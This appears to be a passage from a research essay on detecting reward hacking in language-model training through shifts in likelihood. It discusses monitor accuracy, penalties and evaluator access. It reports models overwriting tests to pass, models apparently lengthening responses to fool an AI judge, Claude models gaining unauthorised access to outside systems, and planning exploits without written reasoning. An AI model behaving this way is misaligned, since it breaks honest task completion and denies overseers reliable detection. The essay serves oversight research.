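$$\begin{aligned}\log\mathrm{PPL}_t(y_t)-\log\mathrm{PPL}_0(y_0) ={}& \big[\log\mathrm{PPL}_t(y_t)-\log\mathrm{PPL}_0(y_t)\big]\\ &+\big[\log\mathrm{PPL}_0(y_t)-\log\mathrm{PPL}_0(y_0)\big]\end{aligned}$$

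The first bracket compares two sets of weights on the same text, and the second compares the old and new samples under the same weights. If perplexity on the model's own samples falls from 4 to 2, but the starting model also gives the new samples a perplexity of 2, the whole change comes from the text. The model may have begun to write more predictable text, such as repetition. Computing the split requires one additional pass of the starting model over the new samples.

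### Confounds in the training run

A higher learning rate moves the weights further in each step, so it usually produces more drift by a given checkpoint. Comparing runs with the same learning-rate schedule is a better way to control for this than plotting drift against reward instead of steps. Hacking itself raises the reward, so a run with hacking and a run without it may be at very different stages when their rewards are equal.

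Overconfidence alone can raise prompt perplexity, and entropy regularisation limits overconfidence. Comparisons of drift should therefore use runs with the same entropy settings. Plotting prompt entropy next to prompt perplexity shows whether a rise in perplexity coincides with growing confidence.

Developers often change the data mix during a run, for example by adding coding problems after a stage of mathematics. Mathematics prompts may then become less probable because the model no longer trains on similar text. If developers log every change to the data, they can check whether a jump in the likelihood curves coincides with one. Dividing the fixed sets by subject also helps, since a change in the mix should affect some subjects more than others, whereas a bug in the scoring program would probably affect them all.

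Thresholds set on one model family should also be retested before they are used on another. Part of the difference Yan and colleagues found between Qwen and the Llama and OLMo models may come from their pretraining data, which no setting in the later training run can correct.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a developer does 200 training runs, 10 of which involve reward hacking. Suppose also that a likelihood signal flags 90% of the runs with hacking and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

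| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No hacking | 38 | 152 | 190 |
| Total | 47 | 153 | 200 |

Only 9 of the 47 alarms are right, or 19%. In general, if a share r of runs involve hacking, the signal flags a share s of those and a share f of the rest, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r+f(1-r)}$$

If hacking occurred in one run in 1,000 instead of one in 20, only about one in 223 alarms from the same signal would be correct.

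An alarm with a 19% chance of being right is a poor reason to cancel a run, but it may be a good reason to inspect one. If inspection catches every hack in the runs inspected, checking the 47 flagged runs would find nine of the ten hacks, whereas checking 47 runs at random would find two or three.

The signal's usefulness depends on how many inspections finding a hack is worth. The developer has to inspect about five flagged runs to find one hack, compared with 153 unflagged runs. If finding a hack is worth fewer than five inspections, the developer shouldn't inspect even the flagged runs. If it is worth more than 153, the developer should inspect every run and doesn't need the signal. Between those values, the developer can save a lot of work by inspecting only the flagged runs.

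Automated transcript monitors are fast enough to use on every run, so likelihood shifts are more useful for deciding which runs people should inspect. When reward rises while evaluation scores fall, Verma recommends first examining the separate components of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour. A person could do the same for runs with an unusual shift in prompt likelihood, including some whose evaluation scores still look healthy.

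Checking a run many times raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 20 checkpoints had an independent 20% chance of a false alarm, almost 99% of clean runs would trigger at least one. The real figure would be lower because successive checkpoints resemble each other. Even so, the developer should set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate for a whole run.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a two-stage search of this kind, which Anthropic ran after its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

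The first stage of that search looked for connections to outside systems, which every such incident requires. But a model might learn to hack with little drift in its prompt predictions, so a likelihood filter could miss whole types of hacking. A developer should therefore inspect some unflagged runs too. In the example above, inspecting 15 of the 153 unflagged runs would have only a 10% chance of finding the missed hack, so it would take many batches of runs to estimate how often the filter misses hacks.

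A filter also misses any incident in data it isn't run on. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found the fourth only after noticing that the search had left out a set of transcripts with internet access.

### When a signal becomes a training target

A developer might go further and train the model to keep the signal low. The signal is informative because it tends to change when the model hacks. But this training rewards any change that lowers the signal, whether the model stops hacking or hacks in a less detectable way. A falling alarm rate then becomes hard to interpret.

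In a 2025 benchmark, researchers measured how imperfect monitors perform in training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems with the same test-overwriting flaw that Zhao and colleagues used. Without intervention, the trained model hacked about 79% of test problems. The researchers tried either penalizing completions that a monitor flagged, by subtracting the reward for a correct answer, or screening them out of the update.

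With a perfect monitor, both methods nearly eliminated hacking, and the models solved more problems than a model trained with a sound grader. The researchers then flipped some of the monitor's verdicts to simulate accuracies of 90% and 70%. Less accurate monitors led to worse coding performance. Across all the monitors tested, accuracy correlated with performance at 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. Penalties prevented hacking better than screening did, but at the same accuracy they harmed performance slightly more, probably because penalizing an honest solution discourages whatever it contains.

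Even a 90% accurate penalty failed in one of three runs, and a little arithmetic explains why. A completion earned 0.5 points for its format and 3 more for passing the tests. The penalty was also 3 points, so a flagged hack kept only the 0.5. With 10% of hacks unflagged, the average reward for a hack was

$$0.9\times 0.5 + 0.1\times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so hacking still earned more than failing honestly, and most honest attempts at hard problems fail. To remove this advantage, the penalty would have to exceed the 3 points divided by the share of hacks flagged, or about 3.33. A larger penalty would also further reduce the reward for any honest solution that the monitor flags by mistake.

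Overall accuracy didn't determine how well a monitor prevented hacking. A probe on the model's activations was about 80% accurate during training, yet no run with the probe penalty learned to hack. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, flagged roughly 85–95% of hacks but was only about 50% accurate because it also flagged many honest solutions. Penalizing the solutions it flagged still gave some protection but considerably reduced coding performance. With screening instead of a penalty, two of the three runs learned to hack.

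Models also showed signs of learning to evade the monitors. In runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In one of these runs, the responses grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. There were too few such runs to establish that the models had learned this because it fooled the judge.

Subtracting a penalty based on prompt likelihood from the reward would have no effect in GRPO. All completions of one prompt share its likelihood, so the penalty would lower their rewards equally and cancel out when GRPO computes the advantages. A developer would have to add the penalty directly to the loss, like the prompt KL penalty. Completion likelihood differs between completions, but a model can raise it by repeating itself.

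A developer can also optimize against a signal without including it in the loss. Suppose a flawed grader leads every run to hack, and the developer discards each flagged run and tries again with a new seed. If the signal misses 10% of these runs, the developer will need ten attempts on average to get an unflagged run, and that run will still be hacking. Repairing the grader after the first flag would avoid this. A second detector that isn't used in training or to choose between runs also lets the developer check whether the first still works.

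### What an evaluator needs to see

An outside evaluator needs the log-probability of every token in a text the evaluator supplies, and a series of checkpoints from the same run, beginning with the starting model. Ordinary access to a released model may not provide either. Generated text is a poor substitute for log-probabilities, because estimating the probability of one rare token takes thousands of samples and a prompt has many tokens.

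The developer could score the evaluator's texts and return the log-probabilities, so the evaluator doesn't need the weights. The evaluator should keep some of those texts secret until training is over, so the developer can't train on them, and should have a way to confirm that the scores come from the right checkpoints. The evaluator also needs the training settings and the log of data changes to account for the confounds above.

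Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more generally for access during development. External evaluators have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, and those tests could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier. Evaluators also can't calculate prompt drift from the final checkpoint alone, because they need an earlier one for comparison.

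METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has worked with quite different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and after reading examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

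Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on offline monitoring during training and evaluations. A reviewer with only a written report can judge the argument for such monitoring but can't rerun the monitoring or try another signal on the same checkpoints.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, although it can require redactions in narrow categories. OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations in November and set out the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares the agreed access with what a likelihood check requires.

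| Evaluator | Agreed access | What a likelihood check might still need |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access | Saved checkpoints from the run of interest |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples from relevant checkpoints, training and evaluation completions, and monitoring records for the largest reinforcement learning run | Log-probabilities of fixed texts |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, and tools and compute for testing | Log-probabilities, if the tools don't provide them |
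| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs | A series of checkpoints and their log-probabilities |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, for monitoring and debugging training runs | A series of checkpoints, if the agreement doesn't include one |

METR's agreement with OpenAI comes close to what the check needs, but permission to sample from a checkpoint doesn't necessarily include permission to obtain the probabilities it assigns to a given text. The difference is small for the developer, because a model computes these probabilities whenever it processes text, so an evaluator could ask for them explicitly when negotiating access.

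NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week pilot and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, so a refusal to provide log-probabilities would at least become public.

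An evaluator with access to evidence may not be allowed to publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Detailed loss curves might be redacted too, since Anthropic considers training information commercially sensitive. Transluce can't publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. An evaluator could reduce the conflict between publication and confidentiality by publishing only whether drift exceeded a threshold fixed in advance, along with the signal's error rates on test runs.

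### The likelihoods that laboratories publish

Base-model perplexity seems to be the closest published counterpart to the training metrics described here. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's measurements and proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity on a fixed set of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after that.

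These figures give one value for each of 13 base models, so they track progress in pretraining but can't show what happens to prompt likelihood during fine-tuning. They suggest that a company can publish likelihoods on private text without releasing the text. Developers could report the five curves from a fine-tuning run in the same way in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks.

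A limit on base-model perplexity would also turn the signal into a target, this time because developers would have an incentive to get around the limit. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among open-weight reasoning models with equal base-model perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. Developers could therefore keep making models more capable through fine-tuning without changing base-model perplexity.

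Lower perplexity may also weaken the transcript monitors that likelihood signals would complement. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that models with lower base-model perplexity can do more after fine-tuning without writing out their reasoning. If a model can plan an exploit without writing the plan down, a monitor that reads its reasoning has less evidence of the exploit. Likelihood signals don't depend on written reasoning, so they would be more useful in that case, provided that tests on labelled runs show they can detect hacking.
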